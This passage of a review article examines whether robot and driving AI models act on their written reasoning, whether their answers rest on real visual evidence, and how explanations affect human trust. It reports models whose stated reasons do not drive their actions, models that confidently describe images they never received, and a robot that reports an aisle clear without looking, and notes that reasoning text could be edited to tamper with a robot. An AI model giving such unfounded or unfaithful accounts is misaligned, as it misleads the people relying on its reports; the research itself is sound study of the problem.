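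The edits changed the arm's gripper commands from the original run in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the edited steps. But swapping "grasp" and "release" changed the commands slightly less often than gibberish did, so the arm was reacting to changes in the text without following its meaning.

The choice of tasks explains some of the disagreement between the studies. In Trinh and colleagues' results, swapping names causes an average drop of about 8 points across all four groups, and Karnik and colleagues' benchmark draws on all four. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Karnik and colleagues' results make a drop of more than about 5 points unlikely. The altered scenes and different editing rules may account for the rest. The studies agree that DeepThinkVLA is insensitive to much of its text. Karnik and colleagues note that the earlier work found that the model responded to object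 names but not to spatial terms, the order of the reasoning or whether the words made sense.

Karnik and colleagues also checked whether the gripper's movements matched the model's text. When the text stated an intention to grasp or release, the fingers moved in the right direction in 9.0% of cases, moved the wrong way in 14.9%, and barely moved in 76.1%. Barely moving is not necessarily a mismatch, because the text can state an intention to grasp a bowl while the arm is still approaching it, before the fingers need to close. The wrong movements are harder to explain. When the stated intention was to release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

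Correcting the robot's written reasoning didn't improve task success either. Karnik and colleagues trained a separate model to spot reasoning that was heading for a mistake and steer it towards a better continuation. The share of correct claims about whether the arm was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success went from 78.9% to 78.3%. The steering changed the result of 145 out of 1,509 attempts, turning 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

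Other robot arms follow their text much more closely. Trinh and colleagues cite a 2026 study called TRAP, which paired reasoning text with mismatched instructions. One model, GraspVLA, completed the task described in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction. Trinh and colleagues also report that corrupting or emptying CoTinyVLA's written plan lowers its success rate. When Zawalski and colleagues rewrote their model's text using human feedback, success on its hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. An engineer can't assume that a result from one arm applies to another.

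### Rewriting a car's reasoning

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning text of four such models. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler, negated the decision, had a language model rewrite the decision, or copied in a decision from another scene. They then measured how far the planned path moved.

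A model might react to any change in wording, even a harmless one. To allow for this, Manalu and colleagues also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect:

$$\Delta_T = d_T - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

Here $d_T$ is the average distance between the paths before and after edit $T$. For comparison, the researchers also measured how far each path moved when they blanked the cameras.

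In two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved their paths by 15.7% of the camera effect on average, while changing its meaning moved them by only 3.3%. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. Its paths moved by 14% to 19% of the camera effect when the researchers changed the decision in the text, and hardly at all when they deleted the text.

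Manalu and colleagues interpret this as weak coupling in all the models, which seems a little harsh for Alpamayo-1.5. Blanking every camera is a drastic change, so a fifth of its effect can still be large. Rewriting the decision moved the end of the car's path by about 2.1 metres on average, more than half the width of a typical lane.

Yet Alpamayo-1.5's unedited text was a poor guide to its steering. In 155 scenes where the text described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side only 71 times, slightly less often than expected by chance. Bends in the road may explain some of the mismatches, because a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right of where it started. But the endpoints of "left" and "right" paths differed by only a centimetre at the median, so the text carried almost no information about where the car went.

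The researchers also erased from the images an object that the model had given as a reason, such as a stopped truck. The new text consistently stopped mentioning the object, so in this respect it was grounded in the images. The path didn't always change with the text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed about the same.

The same model's stated reasoning does appear to affect its braking. When Karnik and colleagues steered Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning towards correct statements in a driving simulator, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7% on 300 difficult clips. On the full set of 888 clips, the fall was small and not statistically significant. In one scene, the model had written that it would accelerate because the light for going straight was green, although the car was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. With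 corrected text, the model planned to slow towards a stop. Together, the two studies suggest that this model's words influence its speed more than its direction, though neither tested this directly.

An older experiment found that the stated reasoning had almost no influence on the driving plan. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained their own driving models, which received the car's speed, recent positions and route as text along with the camera images. When they replaced the decision in the reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, the planning score fell only from 92.6 to 92.4. A model trained without the speed, positions and route scored 54.6.

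The models had apparently learned to continue the car's recent movement, which works well when the test covers only three seconds. Song and colleagues confirmed this by mirroring the recorded sideways movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre also reversed, but in every sample they inspected, the stated reasoning still correctly supported the original direction.

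### Checking for consistency instead

Overwriting text takes many extra runs, and Foutter and colleagues consider it generally impractical as a training target. They propose checking whether the parts of the chain fit together. Their check covers five pairs:

- the image and the scene description
- the scene description and the justification
- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the trajectory
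- the justification and the trajectory

The last pair is included because a vague manoeuvre label could hide a mismatch between the stated reason and the action. For example, a car might label its manoeuvre "yield", give the reason that it needs to slow down for a cyclist, and then swerve without braking.

Each pair gets a score $R(u,v)$ of 1 if the parts are consistent and 0 if they aren't. The score for the whole chain, $\tau$, is the product:

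$$\mathcal{F}(\tau) = \prod_{(u,v) \in \mathcal{C}} R(u,v)$$

A single failed check makes the product zero, so the standard is stricter than it first looks. If each of the five checks passes 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five pass only $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$ of the time, and nearly a quarter of the robot's explanations fail at least one.

In German test scenes, Foutter and colleagues' own planner passed each of the five checks between 69% and 97% of the time, and 61% of its chains passed all five. If failures on the checks were independent, only about 34% of chains would pass all five. The actual rate was higher because failures tended to occur in the same chains.

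Foutter and colleagues prove that a mechanistically faithful model must pass all five checks, given a perfect judge. They argue that if each step comes only from the one before it, it must also fit that step. This implicitly assumes that the links make sense as well as being causal. The warehouse robot that mistook a crouching colleague for boxes gave a faithful explanation, but that explanation would fail the check between image and scene description. The score therefore measures grounding and faithfulness together, and a low score doesn't show which one is missing.

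A robot's stated reason can be consistent with its action without causing it, so passing a consistency test isn't sufficient. For example, a robot could decide to stop based only on an image, and separately use the same image to write a sensible reason for stopping. The reason and the action would match every time, but overwriting the text wouldn't change what the robot does.

AutoVLA's driving seems to match what it writes without depending much on it. In one of Manalu and colleagues' datasets, its path matched the direction it had written in 187 of 202 scenes. But when the researchers copied in a decision from another scene, its path moved only about a centimetre more than it did after a paraphrase. People who compared its words with its driving would be reassured but would learn very little about what determined the car's path. Software that checks whether an action fits the plan just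 before a robot acts has the same limitation, although it can still stop the robot from doing something it didn't announce.

### Training a planner to be consistent

Foutter and colleagues used the five checks to train a driving model. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label 40,000 examples, many with errors they had planted, as consistent or inconsistent. They then trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to reproduce these labels. During reinforcement learning, they rewarded the driving model for an accurate path, a high score from Pinocchio and the right format.

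Gemini judged the planner's whole chain consistent in 61.4% of about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The figure was 57.5% for a planner whose reward came from a model that compared its reasoning with an expert's, and 43.4% for one rewarded only for an accurate path. The reported faithfulness improvements of 4% and 18% are these differences in percentage points. On scenes from the United States, where the training data came from, the differences were 2.4 and 17.4 points.

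The larger gap shows fairly convincingly that rewarding the path alone leaves many inconsistencies. The smaller gap, of four points, is harder to interpret because Gemini both supplied the labels Pinocchio learned from and scored the results, so the planner may partly have learned the biases in Gemini's labels. In 100 examples, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators between 87% and 95% of the time, depending on the check. Four points is small compared with the 5% to 13% of cases where it disagreed.

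Most of the gains were on the checks that involve the trajectory. Foutter and colleagues' planner, which had learned from expert reasoning, also described the scene better and more often based its justification on it. It was slightly less accurate, with paths about 4% further from the expert's than those of the planner trained on paths alone.

None of these figures comes from overwriting the finished planner's text, so they don't show whether that text affects how it drives. This gap is more worrying given the result for another planner, which the researchers trained with a reward based on swapping in other reasoning, a method closer to the overwrite test. Gemini judged that planner consistent 43.9% of the time, hardly better than with the path reward alone. Either the new reward failed to make the planner use its text, or it worked and the consistency score didn't reflect the change.

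Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to be most useful in rare situations, where a model can't rely on familiar patterns. They used Gemini to add a hazard to each of 66 German scenes, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle coming the wrong way or a falling cyclist. They then used Gemini to judge whether the model's written reasoning and planned path were each appropriate for the hazard, and whether the reason given in the text explained the path.

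Their planner met this last standard in 7.6% of cases and Alpamayo-1.5 in 4.6%, which gives the reported 1.6-fold improvement. With 66 scenes, that is about five successes against three, so a different result in one scene would change the ratio a lot. The images were also synthetic, and none of the models had been trained on AI-generated images. Foutter and colleagues describe the results as a sign of direction, not a measure of driving ability.

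The planner's path responded to the hazard in 31.8% of cases and its text in 18.2%, but the path and text were consistent with each other in only 7.6%. Even though the model was trained for consistency, when it reacted to the hazard it usually didn't give the right reason.

Foutter and colleagues tested only driving, and they compared planned paths without having the car drive them, so a small mismatch that grows over several seconds would not show up.

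### Is unfaithful reasoning still useful?

A developer may reasonably accept a mismatch between a robot's stated reasons and what drives its actions if the robot works better. Learning to write about a scene may teach a model to pick out the relevant features, even if what it writes doesn't later affect its actions. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) supports this view. It compares three possible reasons why reasoning helps robots: it improves their internal representation of the scene, it makes learning easier by providing a curriculum, or the extra text gives the model more room to compute. Robots that learned from reasoning text and then worked without producing it kept the improved performance and avoided the delay of generating text. Since these robots produced no reasoning text while working, such text can't have been driving their actions.

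*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It treats reasoning mainly as a way to shape what the model learns, and finds that longer or more detailed text doesn't help by itself. The training text has to be reliable and relevant to the action, and poorly grounded text can worsen the robot's performance. A benefit gained during training would also fit Karnik and colleagues' result that DeepThinkVLA did just as well with its text removed.

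Wu and colleagues, whose robot reasons in numerical vectors instead of words, warn that predicting actions more accurately doesn't prove that the reasoning was good. They therefore add a test during training in which a slowly updated copy of the model has to predict the right movements using the same vectors. This encourages the vectors to carry information that another model can use, but the person working next to the robot still can't read them.

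A robot's written reasoning has to do more than improve its training, mainly because people rely on the text. A warehouse worker who reads "aisle clear" on a screen needs to know whether the robot will act on what it has written. An engineer investigating an accident needs to know this too, and might otherwise spend a week correcting the model's text when the text had no effect on the movement. If the reasoning helped only during training, a developer can keep that benefit and stop displaying the text as the robot's reason.

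Some evidence also suggests that faithfulness can improve performance. The painted hazards are weak evidence for this, but Karnik and colleagues' braking result is stronger. Correcting the text could reduce collisions only because the car acted on it. The same kind of correction did not help DeepThinkVLA, which mostly did not act on its text.

When a robot's written reasoning influences its movements, people can edit that reasoning to correct the robot or to tamper with it. In Trinh and colleagues' experiment, inserting the right object names made many failing attempts succeed, and inserting wrong ones made attempts fail that would have succeeded. Anyone with access to the software that runs after the robot writes its reasoning and before it moves could make either change. Trinh and colleagues point out that existing safeguards, such as filters and confirmation prompts, check the person's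 instruction but not the robot's reasoning. A developer who makes a robot follow its written reasoning will have to protect that reasoning as carefully as the instruction.

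## Can a robot be right without sound evidence, and why is that a risk?

A robot can act on its written reasoning even if it wrote that reasoning without looking at its surroundings. When the robot is right, this fault is hard to notice. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) sent a simulated household robot on 200 trips to find an object, and it failed to reach the object every time. It then correctly answered 45.5% of 800 questions about what could be seen along the way. The same AI model scored 45.4% without any images.

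The test is a version of embodied question answering set in computer-generated houses. For each trip, the researchers first worked out a reference route to the object through one, two, three or at least four rooms. A program logged which objects were in view along that route and turned the log into multiple-choice questions, such as whether the robot first saw a sink before or after a houseplant. It also stored the numbers of the frames (single camera images) that should support each answer.

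Garg and colleagues then kept the questions the same and varied the information they gave the model. They used Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model that handles images and text.

| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 33.0% |
| The answer choices without the question | 39.0% |
| The question, the choices and the name of the room containing the object | 45.4% |
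| The question, the choices and images from its own attempt to find the object | 45.5% |
| The question, the choices and images from the reference route | 57.4% |

The blind baseline here is 45.4%, more than 12 points above chance. The 57.4% shows that the route held useful evidence that the robot failed to collect. The robot travelled about one metre per trip on average, and 172 trips ended because it got stuck. In one trip from a pilot run, it didn't move and correctly answered that no toilet had been visible in the kitchen. A replay of the reference route covered 10.75 metres and led to the same answer and the same mark.

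MomaGraph-R1, a model that builds a small map of objects and their relations before it moves, also reached no targets. It usually got stuck before it could answer anything. It gave 128 usable answers, and 54 were correct, which is 42.2% of the questions it answered but only 6.8% of all the questions in the test. Reporting only the first figure would make the model look about as good as the others.

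### Right answers from the wrong clues

Giving a model images doesn't ensure that it uses what they show. In Garg and colleagues' test, 116 questions are about how many rooms the robot entered. The model got 68.1% of these right with images from the reference route and 28.4% with none. This gain isn't good evidence that the model used the content of the images, because the number of images equalled the number of rooms in 69 of the 116 questions. Always answering with the number of images, whatever they show, would therefore score 59.5%.

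The published counts allow an even better rule. There are never more images than rooms, and when there are three images, the right answer is four rooms more often than three. Answering "two" for one or two images and "four" for three or four gets 81 questions right, or 69.8%, which is slightly better than the model did with the pictures. However, this rule comes from the same questions it answers, and its score doesn't prove that the model was counting images. Garg and colleagues point out that the model may have combined several clues, and that separating them would take an experiment with a fixed number of images or with the content removed.

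Another 102 questions are about whether something disappeared from view, and many of these have a different defect. In one example from the training set, the robot starts out facing a bed, turns away and doesn't see the bed again, so the correct answer to "Was a bed visible at some point but then gone from view later?" is yes. However, the program stored only the first and last frames in which the bed was visible, and neither shows that it later went out of view. A model that relied only on these frames would have no reason to answer yes.

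The stored answer in this example is right, and the frames are genuine and show the right object, but they can't establish the answer. A robot in the warehouse would make the same mistake if it reported "the forklift has left the aisle" and cited two photographs of the forklift in the aisle. An audit record that links each report to images would also contain this mistake unless somebody checked that the images were sufficient.

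The model's scores fit this explanation. It answered about 40% of these questions correctly with the stored frames, whether the researchers took them from the archive or replayed the route, but 61.8% with images from its own failed trips.

### Equal totals can hide different answers

The results for separate groups of questions don't support the conclusion that the robot ignored its camera, even though the model's overall scores were nearly equal, at 45.4% without images and 45.5% with its own. These percentages work out to 363 and 364 correct answers. With its own images, the model got 42 more answers right across four groups and 41 fewer across three others.

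| Group of questions | No images | Its own images |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an object was there | 57.5% | 40.7% |
| Which room something was in | 65.0% | 46.3% |
| Which object the robot saw first | 43.8% | 57.5% |
| Whether something disappeared from view | 36.3% | 61.8% |

So the images changed many answers, and the gains and losses happened to cancel. The losses are easy to understand, because the questions concern the reference route, and a robot that has seen only the corner where it started might answer that there was no kettle in the house. The gains are less impressive than they look, because the published examples of the disappearance questions offer only yes and no, and 36.3% is below the 50% expected from random guessing. The model may have tended to give one answer without images and the other with them, in which case the images changed its guess without giving it useful information.

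There are other reasons to be cautious about the totals. The researchers ran each condition once, with one small model, in a simulator with images of 256 by 256 pixels. Some of the objects in the questions cover as few as 33 of those pixels, which partly explains why the model did poorly even on the reference route. The simulator also ended a trip when the robot stayed in the same position for eight steps in a row, even if it was turning to look around. A higher limit might have let it collect more evidence. The comparison with the reference route also changes two things at once, because the model gets both a better route and frames chosen for each question.

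### Larger models also answer without looking

A larger model wouldn't necessarily fix the problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on six widely used benchmarks of visual understanding, removing the images without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. Some of that comes from lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, which the figure doesn't subtract. But in a separate test, the models confidently described details of the missing images, including licence plates and medical findings, more than 60% of the time.

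Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage. It differs from a guess, because the models did worse when told there was no image and asked to guess. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions, it outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average without receiving any X-rays. This result reflects clues in the questions much more than the model's medical ability.

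These models were not robots and are no longer the newest. The failure would still matter in a robot, because an upload error can cause an image to go missing, and the models continued as though they had received it. A warehouse robot with a dead camera could describe an empty aisle in convincing detail. Asadi and colleagues warn that neither accuracy scores nor the model's written reasoning reveals the problem.

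A robot could also receive a real image of the wrong place, such as the neighbouring aisle. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a training method that stopped a model from basing answers on blank images. Most of the remaining failures involved real images of the right kind but the wrong subject. The training also made the model decline some questions even when it had a valid image.

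A model's score without images or video depends heavily on how people write the questions. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that removing the images hardly changed scores on three spatial tasks but cut scores on others by up to 60 points. On one multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, a model scored 100% without images. On *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a test of memory for first-person video, a text-only model scored 23.8%, where chance is 25%. A stronger text-only model might find clues in the questions that this one missed, but the result suggests that careful question writing can remove most of them.

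Blind baselines test how well a model answers questions without visual input. Garg and colleagues trace their use in embodied question answering to 2018, when an early study found that models could exploit regularities in the questions. A developer who reports that a robot answers 80% of questions correctly should therefore also report the same model's score with the camera off.

### Scoring an answer by what the robot saw

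Another approach is to give less credit for a right answer when the robot's images don't support it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Destination*, did this in EXPRESS-Bench, a set of 2,044 questions about scanned buildings. An agent explores a building and answers in its own words. A vision-language model then acts as judge and gives two scores. The correctness score $\sigma_i$ runs from 1 to 5. The grounding score $\delta_i$ is 1 if the relevant thing is in the agent's final image and the agent describes it accurately, 0.5 if it is there but the description is wrong, and 0 if it isn't there. The overall score multiplies the two:

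$$C = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\sigma_i\,\delta_i}{5}$$

In one example, an agent is asked whether the artwork on the living room wall is colourful. It answers that it is, which matches the reference answer and scores 5 for correctness. But its final image doesn't show the artwork, so it scores 0 for grounding and the answer earns nothing overall.

Jiang and colleagues also report $C^*$, which leaves out the grounding score. An agent that wandered at random scored 62.75 on $C^*$, while one that systematically explored the edges of the known area scored 60.24. When grounding was included, the order reversed, and the random agent scored 36.95 and the systematic one 38.60. Their own agent, Fine-EQA, scored highest on both measures, with 63.95 on $C^*$ and 40.55 with grounding included. Language models that received only the questions scored between 57 and 59 on $C^*$, not far behind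 agents that had explored the building.

Part of the drop from 62.75 on $C^*$ to 36.95 on $C$ comes from wrong answers losing the minimum score they receive on $C^*$, rather than from right answers lacking support. The lowest correctness score is 1, so an agent that gets everything wrong still scores 20 on $C^*$, while $C$ can fall to zero.

The agents' prompt told them to guess when the image didn't provide enough information and to avoid stating uncertainty. One of its worked examples is a random guess about whether a door is open or closed. A robot with different instructions might have admitted that it hadn't seen the artwork. The judge also sees only the final image, so an agent that found the artwork and then walked on could lose credit for a well-founded answer.

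In *EviSeek*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) try to improve the evidence as well as measure it. Before a model starts exploring, their software makes it list what it would need to observe. The model then looks for those things, keeps the useful images and normally answers from them. For example, a warehouse robot might list "the far half of the aisle" and "the space behind the pallet", then move until it had seen both.

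They tested this on 3,436 questions from ESI-Bench, a simulated benchmark in which agents can also handle objects. Here an answer is simply right ($s_i = 1$) or wrong ($s_i = 0$), and $\delta_i$ measures how well the images available at the time of answering could settle the question. Accuracy then splits into a supported part $C$ and a remainder $P$:

$$C = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i s_i, \qquad P = \text{accuracy} - C$$

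| Model and method | Accuracy | Supported ($C$) | Remainder ($P$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, ordinary agent | 45.6% | 31.9% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, EviSeek | 52.7% | 38.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary agent | 55.7% | 43.2% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, EviSeek | 59.3% | 47.8% | 11.5% |

Almost all the extra correct answers came with visual support, which is encouraging, but 20% to 30% of the correct answers in each row lacked it. The agents didn't necessarily guess in those cases, because the simulator also gives them text about what happened, such as whether a stack of objects stayed up, and the judge doesn't count that text as evidence.

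Results on individual tasks show that accuracy and support don't always improve together. On 77 questions about the order of actions, EviSeek raised Qwen's accuracy from 72.7% to 79.2% and the supported share from 15.6% to 74.0%. On 95 questions about partly hidden objects, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 86.3%, while the supported share fell slightly, from 37.9% to 35.3%. Someone who looked only at accuracy would mistake the second change for the greater improvement in perception.

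Li and colleagues also tested a version of EviSeek on EXPRESS-Bench, using a smaller Gemini model. The model scored 53.79 on $C^*$ when it received only the questions, but only 40.09 when it explored with an ordinary agent program. It scored 63.09 with EviSeek and 67.10 with Fine-EQA, which also uses depth measurements and maps. A buyer who compared only the correctness of the answers would have preferred the question-only model to the ordinary agent, even though the question-only model could never have noticed a change in the building.

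### Can a model judge the evidence?

All these grounding scores rely on a model to judge whether an image supports an answer. In EXPRESS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions, decided when the agents should stop, produced their answers and, according to Li and colleagues, served as the official judge. Any weakness in that model could therefore affect every stage. EviSeek's judge on ESI-Bench, GPT-5.5, is much newer and doesn't receive the agent's answer, but it does receive the correct one, which may make it easier to find support in an ambiguous image. Neither team reports comparing its judge's grounding scores with human scores.

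Yang and Fernando (2026) made a similar comparison for a related task in *ERQA-Plus*. People and two models rated the quality of 300 questions about images from robots, including whether each question and its answer fitted the image. Gemini 3 Pro's ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with the human ratings, and Qwen3-VL-32B's had a correlation of 0.18. Yang and Fernando conclude that such models are insufficient as judges on their own.

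A judge may be more reliable at checking visual support than at rating questions, because whether a picture shows a forklift is a less vague matter than how good a question is. Gemini agreed closely with people on Foutter and colleagues' consistency checks. Large differences, like the one on the order of actions, are probably real even if the judge makes some errors, but a difference of one or two points between agents, like some of those on EXPRESS-Bench, may be due to those errors.

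### Two robots at the aisle

An example with invented numbers shows the danger of right answers that lack evidence. Suppose the warehouse aisle is clear on 95% of visits. Robot A looks into the aisle and reports correctly 99% of the time, whether the aisle is clear or occupied. Robot B never looks and always reports "clear".

A manager has one of these robots but doesn't know which. Its first 20 reports all turn out to be right. If each visit is independent of the others, the probability of such a record is

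$$P(\text{20 right} \mid A) = 0.99^{20} \approx 0.82, \qquad P(\text{20 right} \mid B) = 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

The record is only 2.3 times as likely with robot A as with the other robot. If the manager first thought the two equally likely, she should now be about 70% sure that she has robot A. She would need 72 correct reports in a row to be 95% sure.

That calculation assumes that she knows only how many reports were right. Suppose she also knows that the aisle was clear on all 20 visits. The record then slightly favours robot B, by 1.2 to 1, because robot B never makes a mistake in a clear aisle and robot A occasionally does. Another thousand visits to a clear aisle would strengthen the case for robot B, but one correct warning about a forklift would rule it out, because robot B never gives warnings.

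The next table gives the expected results for 1,000 visits when the aisle is occupied 5% of the time and when that rises to 30%, perhaps because the warehouse has moved its loading point.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| **Occupied 5% of the time** | | |
| Accuracy | 99% | 95% |
| Says "clear" when it is occupied | 0.5 | 50 |
| Says "occupied" when it is clear | 9.5 | 0 |
| **Occupied 30% of the time** | | |
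| Accuracy | 99% | 70% |
| Says "clear" when it is occupied | 3 | 300 |
| Says "occupied" when it is clear | 7 | 0 |

At first, the two robots are only four points apart in accuracy. But the worker steps in when she hears "clear", so her risk depends on how often that message is false. It is false about once in 1,900 times with robot A and once in 20 with robot B, which makes the risk more than 90 times as high with robot B. An average over all visits hides this difference because most visits are harmless whatever the robot says.

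Robot B may even be more pleasant to work with on a normal night. It doesn't look, so it never holds anyone up with a false alarm, while robot A does so about once in 100 visits. A worker who is behind on her quota could easily come to prefer robot B.

Her trust would also grow for a bad reason. After a few weeks of empty aisles, she might rely on robot B about 95% of the time, which matches its overall reliability. But her trust has what Lee and See call poor resolution, because it is the same in a clear aisle as in an occupied one, where robot B is always wrong. She can't tell from its message which kind of aisle she is about to enter.

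When the loading point moves, robot B's accuracy falls to 70%, although the robot itself hasn't changed. It gives the same message as before, and the worker's experience of it comes from the old conditions. Robot A stays 99% accurate, but with more forklifts about, its "clear" is now false more often, about once in every 230 times. Even a robot that looks for forklifts therefore needs to be reassessed when the warehouse changes.

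An ordinary accuracy test could easily fail to show the difference between the two robots. In 100 typical visits, only about five would involve an occupied aisle, so robot B would pass more often than not if the company set the pass mark at 95%. In a test with 50 occupied aisles and 50 clear ones, robot B would score 50% and robot A about 99%.

### When a robot learns the shortcut

A developer can unintentionally build a robot like robot B through shortcut learning, in which a model learns to rely on a clue that happened to go with the right answer in training. For example, if most aisles in the training data were empty, a model could do well by learning that aisles are empty. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes the typical result for VLAs as high success in familiar conditions and failure when conditions change.

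Copying experts doesn't prevent this. *PerturBot* (2026) points out that a robot can match an expert's actions without identifying the evidence that should control them. For example, the driving models that Song and colleagues tested mostly continued the car's recent movement. An expert driver also continues in a straight line most of the time, but because the road ahead is clear. *PerturBot* therefore scores a robot partly on whether its action changes when the relevant evidence changes. Robot B would fail this test because a forklift in the aisle doesn't affect what it reports.

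A robot can also act wrongly when its model contains the right information. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) studied how robot policies, the models that choose a robot's movements, respond when the target named in the instruction changes. The policies tended to go for the original target, even though the researchers could recover the new one from the models' internal values. Changing the instruction did alter the predicted movements, but not enough to determine where the robot went.

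*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes a related conflict in π0.5, a vision-language-action model for robot arms. An instruction can help the model find the named object in the image, but it can also trigger a movement directly. When these two effects conflict, increasing the model's attention to the instruction doesn't necessarily help it reach the object's current position. For example, an arm that has always found the cup on the left may reach left when somebody says "cup". In a test kitchen where the cup stays on the left, the arm would appear to be locating it by sight.

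### Is the outcome all that matters?

A warehouse manager might reasonably reply that she cares about injuries, not how a robot arrives at its messages. If the messages are right often enough, it makes no difference to the worker's safety whether the robot looked. This objection has merit. Waymo's safety record covers enough miles to include many unusual situations, so a city can give it considerable weight without knowing what each car relied on at each junction. A clear view also doesn't guarantee a right answer. In Li and colleagues' results, a larger share of the remaining errors came with supporting images after they introduced EviSeek.

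The reply is weaker for a robot with a short record. The manager needs to know how the robot performs when the aisle is occupied. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of occupied aisles, she would need to see it handle about 300 of them in a row without a miss. If one aisle in 20 is occupied, that takes about 6,000 visits. If she just waits for the results, she may learn of each miss only after a worker has stepped in front of a forklift.

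She could instead park a forklift in the aisle 300 times and record what the robot reports, which would still test outcomes, but much better. She would only think of this test, though, if she had already wondered whether the robot was responding to forklifts. Covering the camera would be quicker. If the robot keeps reporting "clear", she has learned within a minute that it will do so without seeing the aisle, which she might not have discovered from thousands of uneventful visits.

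A long record also loses some value when the software, the building or the traffic changes. Knowing what the robot relies on helps the manager judge which changes matter. Moving the loading point is a serious problem for robot B and a smaller one for robot A. Repainting the racks might confuse robot A's camera but be harmless for robot B.

A robot can still reasonably use general knowledge. Knowing that the aisle is usually empty is useful, and a robot that can't see past a pallet may have nothing better to go on. But when robot B says "the aisle is clear," it sounds as if it has looked. It could instead say, "This aisle is usually empty at this hour, but I haven't looked." Its records would support that message, which would be true on every visit, and the worker would know to check for herself.

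## Do a robot's explanations raise trust and improve joint work?

People tend to trust an AI system slightly more when it is more explainable. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Explainability therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. This correlation is weak by the paper's own scale, where "moderate" starts at 0.3, although the abstract describes it as moderate.

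Results also vary widely between studies, and about 78% of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance. Given the between-study variance Atf and Lewis report (0.009), the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4.

Few of the 90 studies seem to concern robots. Atf and Lewis give no count, but their breakdown by topic has no category for robots, and people seem to have read most of the explanations on a screen, including interactive dashboards in 40 studies. Someone reading a dashboard can take their time and isn't standing next to a moving machine. Sixty studies measured trust with questionnaires. The other 30 used interviews and observation, and Atf and Lewis don't explain how they got correlations from those.

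### Why more trust may not be better trust

Even a strong correlation between explanations and trust wouldn't show that explanations help people trust the right systems. In the warehouse example, robot A looks into the aisle, while robot B always reports "clear" without looking. Workers might start out trusting both at 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. If explanations raise both ratings to 5, researchers will find a positive correlation, although the workers are no better at telling the robots apart and are now in more danger from robot B. If explanations instead raise trust in robot A to 6 and lower trust in robot B to 2, the average stays at 4 and the correlation is zero, so a meta-analysis of trust ratings would show no benefit even though these explanations make workers safer.

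To measure calibration, an experimenter therefore has to vary both the robot's ability and its explanations. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, were early to treat calibration as the goal. Previous studies had found that explanations written by people could help users keep trusting a system that sometimes failed. Wang and colleagues compared explanations that software generated. In a companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, they varied both the robot's ability and the content of its explanations. (A POMDP is a mathematical model for choosing actions when the true state of the world is uncertain.) Many later robot experiments varied only the explanation, so they can show that trust rose or fell but not whether the change was justified.

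In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) found that live, detailed displays of a robot's internal decisions raised people's trust more than a text summary did. They also found that the parts of the robot's model best suited to building trust were not necessarily the parts that contributed most to its performance. A developer who chose explanations by how much trust they produced could therefore end up displaying something that has little to do with why the robot succeeds.

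An experiment can still provide some evidence about calibration if it compares two equally good robots. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022) showed 92 people short videos of two simulated humanoids playing Ultimate Tic-tac-toe, a harder form of tic-tac-toe with nine small boards. In two of the three groups, one robot explained its moves while its opponent only announced them. After each video, participants bet on the winner.

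Participants found the robot that explained its moves livelier and more human-like, but they didn't rate it as significantly more competent or intelligent. Ambsdorf and colleagues take this to mean that explanations weren't enough to change people's view of the robot's competence. The result could equally be good news, because both robots used the same playing strategy and it would have been a mistake to think the explaining robot played better.

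In this experiment, a neural network chose each of the robot's moves, and separate software then justified the move using 12 hand-written rules. The explanations were therefore not the robot's real reasons, although a statement such as "I have blocked my opponent here" could still accurately describe the game.

### When a robot refuses to help

Explanations may matter more when a robot does something unwelcome. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate, and some fires took both of them to put out. Halfway through, the player called for help and the robot refused for 30 seconds because it was helping somebody else out of the building, which the player couldn't see. Half the players got only the message "I'm busy," while the other half learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first.

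Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points during play. They also filled in a longer trust questionnaire before and after the game.

| Average trust | "I'm busy" | With the reason |
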